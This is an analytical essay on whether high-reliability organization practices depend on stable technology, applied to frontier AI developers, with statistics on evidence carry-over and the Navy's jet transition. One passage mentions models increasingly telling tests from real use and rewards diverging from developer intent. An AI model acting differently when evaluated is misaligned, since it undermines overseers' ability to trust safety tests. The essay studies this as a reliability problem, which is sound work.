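# Does high reliability require stable technology? The question applied to frontier machine learning

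## High-reliability organizations and frontier AI developers

A high-reliability organization is one that runs hazardous technology at high tempo for long periods with almost no serious failures. The usual examples are air traffic control, the flight decks of American aircraft carriers and some nuclear power plants. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organizations in the mid-1980s. Hospitals have since tried to copy their practices, and some computer scientists recommend them for artificial intelligence.

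Critics of the research on high-reliability organizations point out that the organizations it describes knew their technology well and changed it slowly. The companies that build the most capable AI models do neither. If the critics are right, the practices of high-reliability organizations may not work for these companies, even if the companies adopt them faithfully.

### Normal accidents

The research began with a puzzle set by the sociologist Charles Perrow. He had taken on a position paper about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Until then he had explained organizations mainly by who holds power in them, but *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) recalls that he quickly decided something else was at work. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984.

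The argument rests on two properties of a system. The first is complexity, which means that the parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand as they happen. Perrow's example, in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. An assembly line is simpler, because a stoppage in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. The second property is tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads quickly because there is little slack between the parts. A dam is tightly coupled but not very complex. A university is complex, but it is not tightly coupled because somebody can always stand in for an absent teacher.

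In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody planned for, and the tight coupling will spread the damage before the operators understand it. Perrow calls this a normal accident because the system's structure makes it inevitable, though it may be very rare. Extra safety devices may not prevent such accidents, because they add parts that can themselves fail and interact.

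Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators would have coped easily with any one failure alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. More than half of the reactor core melted, and Perrow thinks the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

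Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway, so he excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where he blames management. Three Mile Island fits the definition a little awkwardly, since he also writes that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed by the thought that trying harder would not have saved them in the end. He concluded that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, shrink them, or rebuild them with simpler interactions and more slack.

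Perrow also doubted that one organization could be both centralized and decentralized, as he thought a tightly coupled, complex system required. Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when the system is also complex, decisions have to be left to the people close to the equipment, since only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

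### The Berkeley reply

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, soon joined by Karl Weick, noticed that some hazardous organizations were having far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory led them to expect. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the three cases they chose to study: the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. By that account, the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was added later, but Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, remembers it as one of the original three. The team relied on close observation because a questionnaire is of little use to researchers who do not yet know the basics of the work.

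The team found that the same organization was centralized at some times and decentralized at others, which directly answers Perrow's trap. Routine decisions followed the hierarchy. When the tempo rose or something went wrong, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, and moved back afterwards. The team also found constant training, several channels for any safety-related message, and people whose jobs included checking others' work.

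As a working rule, researchers studied organizations that did hazardous work and had a good safety record over a long period. Rochlin later drew up a fuller list of criteria. One is that the organization cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output. Another is that it avoids learning its main task by trial and error, for fear that a single error could end its operations.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) strongly criticizes a well-known flaw in the rule. Researchers who pick organizations for their good records and then list what those organizations do have not shown that the practices produced the records, because organizations with bad records may do the same things. Perrow similarly criticizes accident investigators, who find conditions A and B after a disaster and blame them without looking for plants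 that had both conditions but no disaster. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects on the outcome. She adds that her team knew little about the organizations' pasts, and that all of them had taken many years to reach the performance the team saw. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence of how a mature organization stays reliable, but much weaker evidence of how an organization becomes reliable.

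It is also less of a refutation of Perrow than it first appears. Leveson and her co-authors, who come mostly from engineering, point out that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers built in slack. They split the airspace into sectors, limited the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow says that separation rules made the system less tightly coupled. If so, the Berkeley group had found a hazardous system that avoids accidents, but perhaps not a tightly coupled one. In a 1993 book on near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan judged Perrow's theory the better guide. La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals.

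### Five habits

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted attention from the structure of these organizations to what people in them do from moment to moment. They held that reliability comes from collective mindfulness, meaning shared habits of attention to small failures and surprises. They listed five, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarizes for a computing audience:

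- Preoccupation with failure: people report and study every mistake and near miss, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: people with different expertise examine the same event, and reviewers argue against the convenient explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always keeps a current picture of what the system is doing and checks whether the known inputs explain it.
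- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising, so that they can contain a surprise that no plan covered.
- Underspecification of structures: decisions go to the person who knows most about the problem, and anyone may raise an alarm and stop work.

Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed the fifth habit "deference to expertise", the name they use in *Managing the Unexpected*, their short guide for business managers. An example from the 1999 paper, retold in the Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, illustrates the first habit. When a sailor reported a lost tool, every aircraft was grounded, and the sailor received a commendation.

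The three authors meant the habits as an answer to Perrow. In their view, people who attend to detail understand more of a complex system, and people who are ready to interrupt a process put slack back into it. The habits may not achieve that much, but they do not obviously depend on complete knowledge. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout adapted from Weick and Sutcliffe's 2001 book, records that staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor deduced all the ways the plant could fail, which suggests that they did not think they fully understood its technology.

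### Reliability and safety

Engineers distinguish reliability from safety, but the high-reliability literature mostly treats them as the same thing. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant that produces on schedule while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe.

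Leveson and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. Unfolding the legs during the descent produced spurious signals in the leg sensors. Engineers expected this noise, and it did not mean that the legs had failed. But the programmers had understood a signal from the legs to mean that the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines while it was still in the air. The legs, software and engines all performed as specified, and the lander crashed because the designers had not accounted for how the parts would interact.

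That account needs a small qualification, because the craft sent no data during its descent and the review board behind JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) had to infer the cause. The board had little doubt about the engine shutdown but could not exclude other failures. It also wrote that the software "did not behave in the manner intended", which is compatible with Leveson's version because software can meet its written requirements and still not do what people wanted. Before the landing, a team at JPL, the NASA laboratory in charge, had listed this failure as a possibility, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

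The distinction applies to AI with little adjustment. A chatbot that never goes offline and answers every question fluently is a reliable service, but if it tells a user how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that answer is an accident. For the hazards that matter here, the "serious failures" in the definition of a high-reliability organization therefore have to be harmful events, whether or not any component broke.

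### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains and releases AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The stages below follow the description in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed.

The first big step is pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous collection of text, images and other material and feeds it to a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. For text, the task is essentially to predict what comes next. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which engineers call weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful.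 Nobody has written its behaviour as instructions, as a programmer would in ordinary software.

Post-training then shapes that behaviour. Engineers may train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a reward or penalty. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer or, for mathematics and computer code, come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and the two can differ, as with the lander's software.

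Staff and sometimes outsiders evaluate the model between rounds of training and again before release, measuring its capabilities and probing for dangerous ones. The results leave much uncertain. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. The experts also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform, or what risks it will pose, in real use. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, which makes a reassuring result harder to interpret.

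Next the developer builds the model into a product, with a chat window, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and connections for other companies' software. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which they cannot undo. Otherwise the developer runs the model on its own or rented computers, watches how people use it and makes corrections, often by further training.

The company or its customers also increasingly run the model as an agent, with additional software that lets it plan, remember, browse the web and operate a computer in pursuit of a goal. An agent runs with much less human supervision than a conversation involves. People then have less time to step in before a mistake does harm, which in Perrow's terms is tighter coupling.

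A frontier developer designs, tests and operates its own models, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew does not design its aircraft. The developer then replaces each model with a new version, which is trained separately and may behave differently. Some of the differences are emergent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody predicted from earlier models. Researchers still understand little about how any of these models work internally.

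### Borrowed practices

Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that wherever AI bears on high-risk decisions, people and machines together must function as a high-reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. He was writing about users of AI. Police staff who run face recognition at a public event can check each alarm by hand, but an officer whose body camera runs the same software cannot do so during a gunfight. Such checks are needed: over 15 deployments at public events, South Wales Police had 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches.

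When applied to companies that build AI, the advice faces the critics' objection that reliability of this kind requires well-understood technology, slow change and settled procedures (the stability condition). Is the objection correct? If so, can a frontier developer meet the condition in at least some parts of its work?

The answer matters because the practices are easy to copy. A developer can set up a channel for reporting near misses, appoint reviewers to argue against each release and give every engineer the right to halt a training run. But a near-miss report helps only if somebody can recognize a near miss, and if what they learn from one model version still holds for the next. Otherwise, the company only looks reliable, and may take more risk as a result. The name adds to the danger. Bourrier describes how "high-reliability organization" turned from a research topic into a marketing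 label, and Roberts shares Weick's worry that those who have earned the title will feel free to move on to other things.

Some historical cases can help test whether high reliability requires stable technology, though laboratory experiments cannot settle the question. The US Navy put jets on its carriers and reactors in its submarines when both technologies were new. Air traffic controllers used much the same system for decades. NASA flew an experimental spacecraft on a schedule, and California's grid operator had to keep supplying electricity after its procedures had stopped working.

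## What the stability condition says and why it might hold

In 1991 Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini of the Berkeley group published *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, an article on why existing theories of organization could not explain the carriers, the air traffic controllers and the power company. Leveson and colleagues later based much of their critique on a few sentences in it about how well these organizations understood their equipment, so the exact wording matters.

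### La Porte and Consolini's text

These organizations could not risk learning their main work by trial and error, so they had to know beforehand what would happen. La Porte and Consolini describe a well-understood technical core, meaning the equipment and processes that do an organization's main work. They say the staff had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of operations.

The word "nearly" matters. The staff know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", but they fear this knowledge will lull them into thinking they have prepared for every contingency. La Porte and Consolini add that a bit of uncertainty can trigger disaster.

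La Porte and Consolini also attribute this stability to the organizations themselves. They write that a "drive for operational predictability" has led to technical processes that are relatively stable and that each organization understands quite well. For example, an organization that wants to know what its equipment will do might turn down most modifications, test the rest for a long time and write down what it learns. Researchers who studied it twenty years later would find stable technology, whatever the technology was like at the start.

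The organizations also kept changing. La Porte and Consolini saw people learn by trial and error "in the small", including with new technology. This is compatible with avoiding trial and error in the main operations, as long as the organization can survive the failure of a small trial. For example, a carrier crew might try new deck equipment with a single aircraft on a calm day, long before relying on it at night in bad weather.

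The stability condition therefore has a strict reading and a loose one. On the strict reading, an organization whose equipment is new and poorly understood cannot be highly reliable until the equipment matures, whatever the staff do. On the loose reading, an organization can make its technology stable by studying it and limiting changes, if it accepts moving more slowly. La Porte and Consolini's text fits the loose reading better. The difference matters a lot to a company with a new technology, because on the strict reading it can only wait for the technology to mature.

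### The critics' version

Leveson and colleagues slightly misquote the article. Their quotation joins sentences from two different pages, replaces "operational predictability" with "technical predictability", and omits the remark about uncertainty triggering disaster. "Operational" is broader because it covers people and procedures as well as machines. The omission also makes the staff sound surer of themselves than they do in the original.

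Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) go further in another version of the critique, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, and speak of "perfect knowledge". They infer that systems people understand this well cannot be complex in Perrow's sense. If so, high-reliability organizations fall outside his theory by definition and cannot count against it. But La Porte and Consolini did not claim perfect knowledge. Someone who knows nearly everything about a plant can still meet a combination of faults that nobody has thought of, and Perrow's theory is about such rare combinations.

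These slips do not undermine the main argument, which begins with the objection that researchers picked organizations for their good records. Roberts had proposed counting an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous business would pass this test, since one can imagine a failure at every second of its operation. They would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. By that standard, they say, carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

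Low uncertainty is the next limit. If people know nearly everything about a system, standard engineering methods can make it safer fairly easily. Most hazardous systems have to run before anybody understands them that well, because society is seldom willing to wait, perhaps for decades, while researchers learn more. Dulac and colleagues also distinguish the danger of a hard task from the danger of a poorly understood system. Landing on a carrier is dangerous because it is very hard to do, even though the crew know how the equipment works. Constant training and cross-checking are sensible answers to a hard task, but they may do much less against a design fault that nobody has imagined.

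Leveson and colleagues write that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and that aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75. Stable processes gave both organizations the chance to learn from experience. A company that competes on innovation cannot copy this and stay in business. They attribute the stability of air traffic control to repeated inability to introduce new technology successfully and safely, and deny that anyone wanted to avoid change. This may not be much of a disagreement with La Porte and Consolini, because an organization that rejects any new system it cannot introduce safely will also end up with old technology.

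Their remaining point is that safety conflicts with some organizations' goals more than others'. In peacetime, a carrier flies largely to train people to launch and land safely, and the captain loses little by cancelling flights in bad weather. A chemical company exists to make chemicals, so safety limits how it may work and often conflicts with output. The clearest case they found of an organization that puts safety first is a US Navy programme that protects submarines from flooding, where there is little conflict because a flooded submarine cannot do its job. This matters for any company, but it is separate from the stability condition, since a firm with thoroughly familiar technology could still cut corners to meet a deadline.

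The selection problem counts against the critics' explanation too. Every organization in the sample, as the critics describe it, also had stable technology, so the sample can't show that stability produced the good records either. Separating the two explanations requires organizations that had either the practices or the stability, but not both. Leveson and colleagues conclude only that the practices "may not apply" elsewhere or may be much harder to use, which is weaker than saying that high reliability requires stability. In a rival account, collective mindfulness, reliability comes from habits of attention. Leveson's alternative is to design safety into the whole system from the top down. Knowing how stability could produce reliability would help in judging between it and its rivals.

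### Four parts of the condition

"Stable technology" covers at least four things: people know why the technology behaves as it does, it changes slowly, they often see the results of their actions, and they follow settled procedures. Old industries tend to have all four, which makes it hard to see that each one helps in a different way.

**Causal knowledge** lets people predict what equipment will do in new circumstances. An engineer who knows why a pipe cracks can identify which other pipes will crack before they do. Causal knowledge also helps people recognize a near miss, because they can tell a harmless oddity from the beginning of an accident. They can also work out which parts of a system a proposed change could affect. But people may understand every component and still miss an interaction between them, as the designers of the Mars Polar Lander did.

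Slow change protects what people have already learned. Even a repair can destroy some of that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that trying to fix one fault in a program may introduce another, and that nobody can put a limit on how much worse the new one might be. The only way they see to regain confidence after a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. If the program changes again before then, the wait starts over. They also note that engineers often use software to build radically new systems, which benefit little from knowledge of earlier successful designs.

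**Frequent feedback** lets people correct errors while they are still small. A landing crew does the same job many times a day and knows within seconds whether it went well. Even a careful planner learns much more slowly if decisions take ten years to show their effects. Feedback works best on common faults, though. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. The estimated average time to the next failure was about 289 units of running time by the 40th failure and 1,054 by the 130th. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold between those two points, but the program had become less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain are rare. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about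 once in 5,000 years of running.

No organization can wait 5,000 years to learn from a disaster. People therefore learn a lot from frequent operation about the mishaps they see every week, but little about the disaster they fear most, unless small mishaps share causes with large ones. People who study near misses assume that they do, and they can tell whether this is true in a particular case only if they understand the causes.

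Settled procedures make one operation resemble the next. New staff can learn them, colleagues can notice departures from them, and people can use the record of last year's operations to learn about this year's. They also make it safe to give authority to junior people. A right to stop the work, for example, makes an organization safer only if somebody has already established that stopping is safe. La Porte and Consolini observed that the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor can use this authority only to move to a state that everyone knows is safe, since there is usually little other traffic near a carrier. Aborting a landing is less clearly safe at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

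An organization can have some of these without the others. Engineers may understand a new machine very well before it has any operating record. Operators may run a machine by the same routine for years and collect plenty of feedback without anyone learning why it works. Under the strict version of the stability condition, reliability requires all of them. But one or two may well account for most of the reliability, or more of one may make up for less of another.

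### What a clean record proves

Simple statistics show how slow change and frequent feedback are related. If an organization has done something n times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, for n above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of this rule, which applies when they report a series of operations without complications. After 100 such operations, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3%.

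The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives approximately p = −ln(0.05)/n for small p. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a record this good would be unlikely, but that does not mean the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound.

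The following figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real organization's safety. A carrier that completed 16,000 landings without a serious accident would have an upper bound of 3/16,000, or about 1 in 5,300, on its accident rate. If air traffic controllers handled aircraft 375 million times without a collision, the bound would be about 8 in a billion. The controllers' bound is lower because they have had over 20,000 times as many chances to fail, not necessarily because they are more careful than the carrier's crew.

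The same formula can require a great deal of experience. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker needs 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider engineers who already have good reason to trust the design, for example because a simple backup system can stop the car and they have checked that system thoroughly. These engineers need only 69 million miles if they have 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if they have 10%. The comparison with 275 million is a little rough, because the other two figures come from a Bayesian method, in which 95% confidence is a probability that the claim is true, unlike in the formula above.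 Still, it shows that causal knowledge can replace a great deal of experience, and that engineers who wrongly believe they have such knowledge will stop testing far too early.

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) observes that even an inference from coin tosses assumes a stable mechanism. The same coin has to be tossed in the same way. For a service built on a language model, the mechanism includes the model's weights, its standing instructions, its filters and the software that sends each request to one model or another. A change to any of these, or in what users ask for, can make earlier evidence less relevant.

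The trials also have to be independent. Suppose landings went well or badly in groups of 20, because a whole day's flying shared the same weather and the same tired crew. Then 16,000 landings would carry as much information as 800 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 270. Somebody also has to notice the failures. A collision is hard to miss, but a wrong answer that a user believes may never be recorded. If such failures are missing from the record, a large n gives a tight bound that is wrong.

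### What survives a change

When the technology changes, only some of the old evidence may still apply. Carry-over, written r, is the share that does. If r is 0, each new version starts with no evidence, while an r of 1 means all the old evidence still applies and the organization can keep adding to it.

Suppose each version completes n trials without a failure before the next one replaces it. At the end of its run, the current version has its own n trials behind it. The version before contributes rn, the one before that r²n, and so on. The total is

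n + rn + r²n + r³n + … = n/(1 − r).

Evidence would grow without limit if the technology never changed, but with repeated change it levels off at n/(1 − r). The 95% bound on the failure rate therefore cannot fall below 3(1 − r)/n, even if the organization never has a failure. The table gives the result for 16,000 trials per version.

| Carry-over (r) | Evidence levels off at | Lowest possible 95% bound |
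|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16,000 trials | 1 in 5,300 |
| 50% | 32,000 trials | 1 in 10,700 |
| 90% | 160,000 trials | 1 in 53,000 |
| 99% | 1.6 million trials | 1 in 530,000 |
| 99.5% | 3.2 million trials | 1 in 1.07 million |

To show a failure rate below 1 in a million, the organization needs the equivalent of 3 million clean trials, which requires a carry-over of about 99.5%. At 99%, it will never reach that total. Even at 99.5%, it needs about 550 versions, compared with about 190 batches of the same size if nothing ever changed. For very rare failures, then, technology that looks almost stable may be a much less useful source of evidence than technology that is stable.

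An organization that changes its equipment half as often completes twice as many trials per version, which doubles the ceiling even if r stays the same. Smaller changes also raise the ceiling, by increasing r. High volume can make up for low carry-over if people can see the failures. A service with a billion independent uses per version could show a very low rate of visible errors without any evidence from earlier versions, but only at the end of each version's life. On the day of a release, the new version has no trials of its own, and its inherited evidence, rn/(1 − r), is zero when r is zero.

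The arithmetic is about what an organization can know from its record. A new machine may be extremely safe before anybody has evidence of it, and an old one may owe its good record to luck. The record affects reliability because people use it to decide which faults to repair, how much to trust a warning and when to stop. They make those decisions badly when the record is thin, though they may have other grounds for them, such as the engineers' prior confidence in the driverless car.

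### How large is carry-over?

A single number r is a simplification, since a change to a car's brakes may invalidate all the evidence about its stopping distances but leave the evidence about its headlights intact. In practice, assessors often avoid the question of how much old evidence still applies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that people usually either reuse the old evidence in full or discard it.

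They also work through an intermediate case, in which a driverless car has run safely in a city through the winter and must now run there in summer. The car is the same, and summer has fewer dangerous combinations of weather, darkness and traffic, so the assessor is 90% confident that it will do no worse. Here, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving helps less and less. With 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises this only to 89.9%.

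The 12% figure is surprisingly low for an unchanged car in an easier season because the method deliberately assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. If every change in a technology had the same effect, an organization's whole history would add only about 14% to the evidence from its current version. The method gives the amount of old evidence that a very cautious person could defend using, and the amount that is actually relevant may be much larger.

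Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a new version of the car itself. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no new miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, more than a quarter of the original test. At 80% it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version drove, because the old version started with strong direct confidence in its design, while the new one has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than its predecessor.

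At 80% confidence, a longer clean record for the old version at first reduces the testing that the new one needs, but beyond a certain point it increases the testing needed. A very long clean record is easiest to explain if the old version was extremely safe. The worst case is then that the old version was extremely safe and the new one is not, and the old version's miles cannot rule that out.

Overestimating carry-over may be the more dangerous mistake. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that when engineers start with data on an old system and update their estimate as the new one runs, the more old data they have, the more slowly the estimate moves to the new system's true failure rate. Suppose an organization has a million clean trials and then introduces a version that fails once in 1,000. After 10,000 trials of the new version and 10 failures, the pooled record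 still gives a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low.

Engineers who use service records as formal evidence closely track changes to the equipment. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation that equipment at the two most demanding safety levels have a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. The documentation lets a later assessor judge which hours still count as evidence after a change.

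That judgement cannot come from the old record alone. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* points out that somebody has to estimate how the change will affect reliability, and that only experts can do this. They can do it well if they know how the parts of the system affect one another. For example, if they can show that a new component cannot affect the emergency shutdown, they can keep the evidence about the shutdown and retest the rest. Designers can help by isolating the parts they expect to change.

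An organization needs its past evidence about a technology to apply to the current version, and stability is one way to get this. If the technology does not change, the evidence stays valid even when nobody knows exactly why the technology works. An organization that frequently changes its technology has to either know what each change left untouched or collect enough new evidence on every version before much depends on it.

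## Aircraft carriers during the change to jets

In the fifteen years after the Second World War, the US Navy replaced much of the technology it used to fly aircraft from ships. Engineers did not yet understand the new aircraft well, and nobody had an operating record for them, so the Navy gathered evidence by flying them. By the 1980s its carriers had become the best-known example of a high-reliability organization. Their history can help show whether reliability can develop while technology is changing, or only afterwards.

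### Learning at sea

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) begins its account in 1946, when carrier crews were well practised with propeller aircraft that flew at half the speed of sound and landed on a straight deck. Over the following years the Navy brought in jets, which needed new routines for launching, landing, fuelling and maintenance. It also angled the landing strip away from the ship's centreline, so that a pilot who missed the arresting cables could fly off and try again. Crews had to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft. Landing lights and radar then moved control of each approach to the ship.

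No book explained how to fit the new equipment into existing work, and crews could practise only at sea. They learned on the job and wrote little of it down. Rochlin and colleagues call such an organization self-designing, because the people who do the work gradually arrange it for themselves. In their view, no planner could have laid out all the tasks and how they depend on one another, and probably nobody in the Navy knew them all. This seems to conflict a little with La Porte's later remark that staff had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side, but both claims can be true if thousands of people each know their own part very well.

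Rubel (2010), a retired naval aviator, gives a much grimmer account of the same years in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*. Rubel writes that in 1946 nobody knew that a fast jet needed backup hydraulics, automatic stabilization or an ejection seat. Designers found out by trial and error, and each new model corrected faults in earlier ones. The Navy ordered some models into production before it had finished testing them, because it feared Soviet jet bombers and feared losing its role to the new US Air Force. Twenty-two Navy fighters made their first flights between 1945 and 1959, and only five did in the next 46 years.

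The Navy adopted jets faster than it had planned. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, its policy was to introduce them slowly, and it experimented with aircraft that had both piston and jet engines. By June 1950 it had largely given up on these mixed-engine aircraft.

That year, a carrier group off Korea tried to move 64 jets from a departing carrier to its replacement. The decks were pitching and the weather was bad at the airfields ashore. The planners had not properly allowed for how quickly jets run out of fuel, and the pilots wrecked several aircraft landing them.

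Pilots who had spent years flying at propeller speeds tended to find jets harder than newcomers did. When the Navy introduced a large jet bomber, the A-3 Skywarrior, former pilots of land-based patrol aircraft had so many accidents and difficulties that the commander of the Sixth Fleet asked for carrier-trained pilots only. The carry-over formula never gives old evidence a value below zero, but some of these pilots' old habits were harmful.

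### The accident record

In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew. Rubel, who takes the figures from the Naval Safety Center's database, puts the accident rate well above 50 per 100,000 flying hours, and much higher for jets flying from carriers. In 2015 seven aircraft were destroyed, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

That is a roughly 110-fold fall, but some of it reflects less flying. A rate per flying hour corrects for this and for fleet size, since a smaller fleet flies fewer hours. *Approach*, the Naval Safety Center's magazine, gives the rate for July 1955, when its first issue appeared. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* gives a figure for 1979, and Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with '14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015) gives later averages.

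| Period | Serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Well above 50 | Rubel |
| July 1955 | 38.18 | *Approach* |
| 1979 | 6.5 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1980–2000, average | 2.55 | Navy Times |
| Ten years to 2014, average | 1.10 | Navy Times |

The rate fell by a factor of at least 45, so less flying probably accounts for a factor of about two. The comparison is rough because the Navy may have changed what it counts as a serious accident. Today it counts any accident that kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or does at least $2.5 million of damage. Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* explains that more expensive components push more accidents over the cost threshold, which makes recent rates look slightly worse. The improvement is also not permanent. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest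 In 11 Years* (2025) reports 11 of the most serious flight accidents so far that year.

### What brought the rate down

The popular explanation for safer carrier flying is that the ships improved. The blog Steeljaw Scribe's *Chronicles of Naval Aviation* credits the angled deck above everything else, and The Christian Science Monitor reports general agreement that three British inventions made carrier flying safer: the angled deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing system. The mirror showed pilots whether their approach was too high or too low, which an officer had previously signaled with paddles.

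The dates only partly fit. Navy pilots tested a simulated angled deck on the carrier *Midway* in May 1952, according to HistoryCentral's copy of the official chronology. The Navy fitted a rudimentary one to the *Antietam* later that year, according to a timeline in the forum thread *US Navy Crash Stats*. Commander Robert Dose made the first landing with the new mirror on 22 August 1955. The mirror was in routine use by 1957, according to *A New Age (1954-1959)*, a Navy picture history. The accident rate had therefore fallen from above 50 to 38 before any pilot landed with the mirror.

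In the Pritzker Military Museum and Library's *Vice Admiral Robert Dunn transcript*, Dunn, a retired vice admiral who once commanded the Naval Safety Center, raises a bigger difficulty, which is that about 80% of the flying behind these figures was not from carriers. If carrier flying had been four times as dangerous per hour as the rest, it would have caused half of the accidents, and preventing all of them would only have halved the overall rate. The new decks may have saved many lives on the ships, but they cannot explain most of a 45-fold fall.

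Dunn describes training and procedures that varied from squadron to squadron. In the early 1950s each squadron's commander or operations officer set its procedures, which changed when a new officer took over. A pilot might prepare for an unfamiliar aircraft by reading the handbook and finding the controls blindfolded. One anti-submarine squadron lost all 22 of its aircraft in a single six-month cruise. The Pentagon's flight safety branch had six officers.

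In 1953 a Marine transport aircraft flew into trees after taking off from a Florida airfield, killing 40 of the 42 trainee officers on board and five of the six crew. Investigators could not find the cause. James Flatley, the new head of the Navy's aviation safety office, responded with a 64-page letter to the chief of naval operations. Rubel credits the letter with changes that did a lot to make Navy pilots more disciplined.

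A second push came after 1956, when the Navy introduced six new types of fast jet and the accident rate in new types became alarming, according to *RAG CVG-4 Formed* in Naval Aviation News. Around then, an admiral noticed that east coast pilots landed the A-4 Skyhawk with its speed brakes closed while west coast pilots landed it with them open, and asked why. From 1958, special training groups taught every pilot the same way to fly each aircraft. A pilot practised flying on instruments, studied the aircraft on the ground and rehearsed emergencies in a simulator before flying it with an instructor following in another aircraft. Dose, by then a captain, ran the Atlantic Fleet's group.

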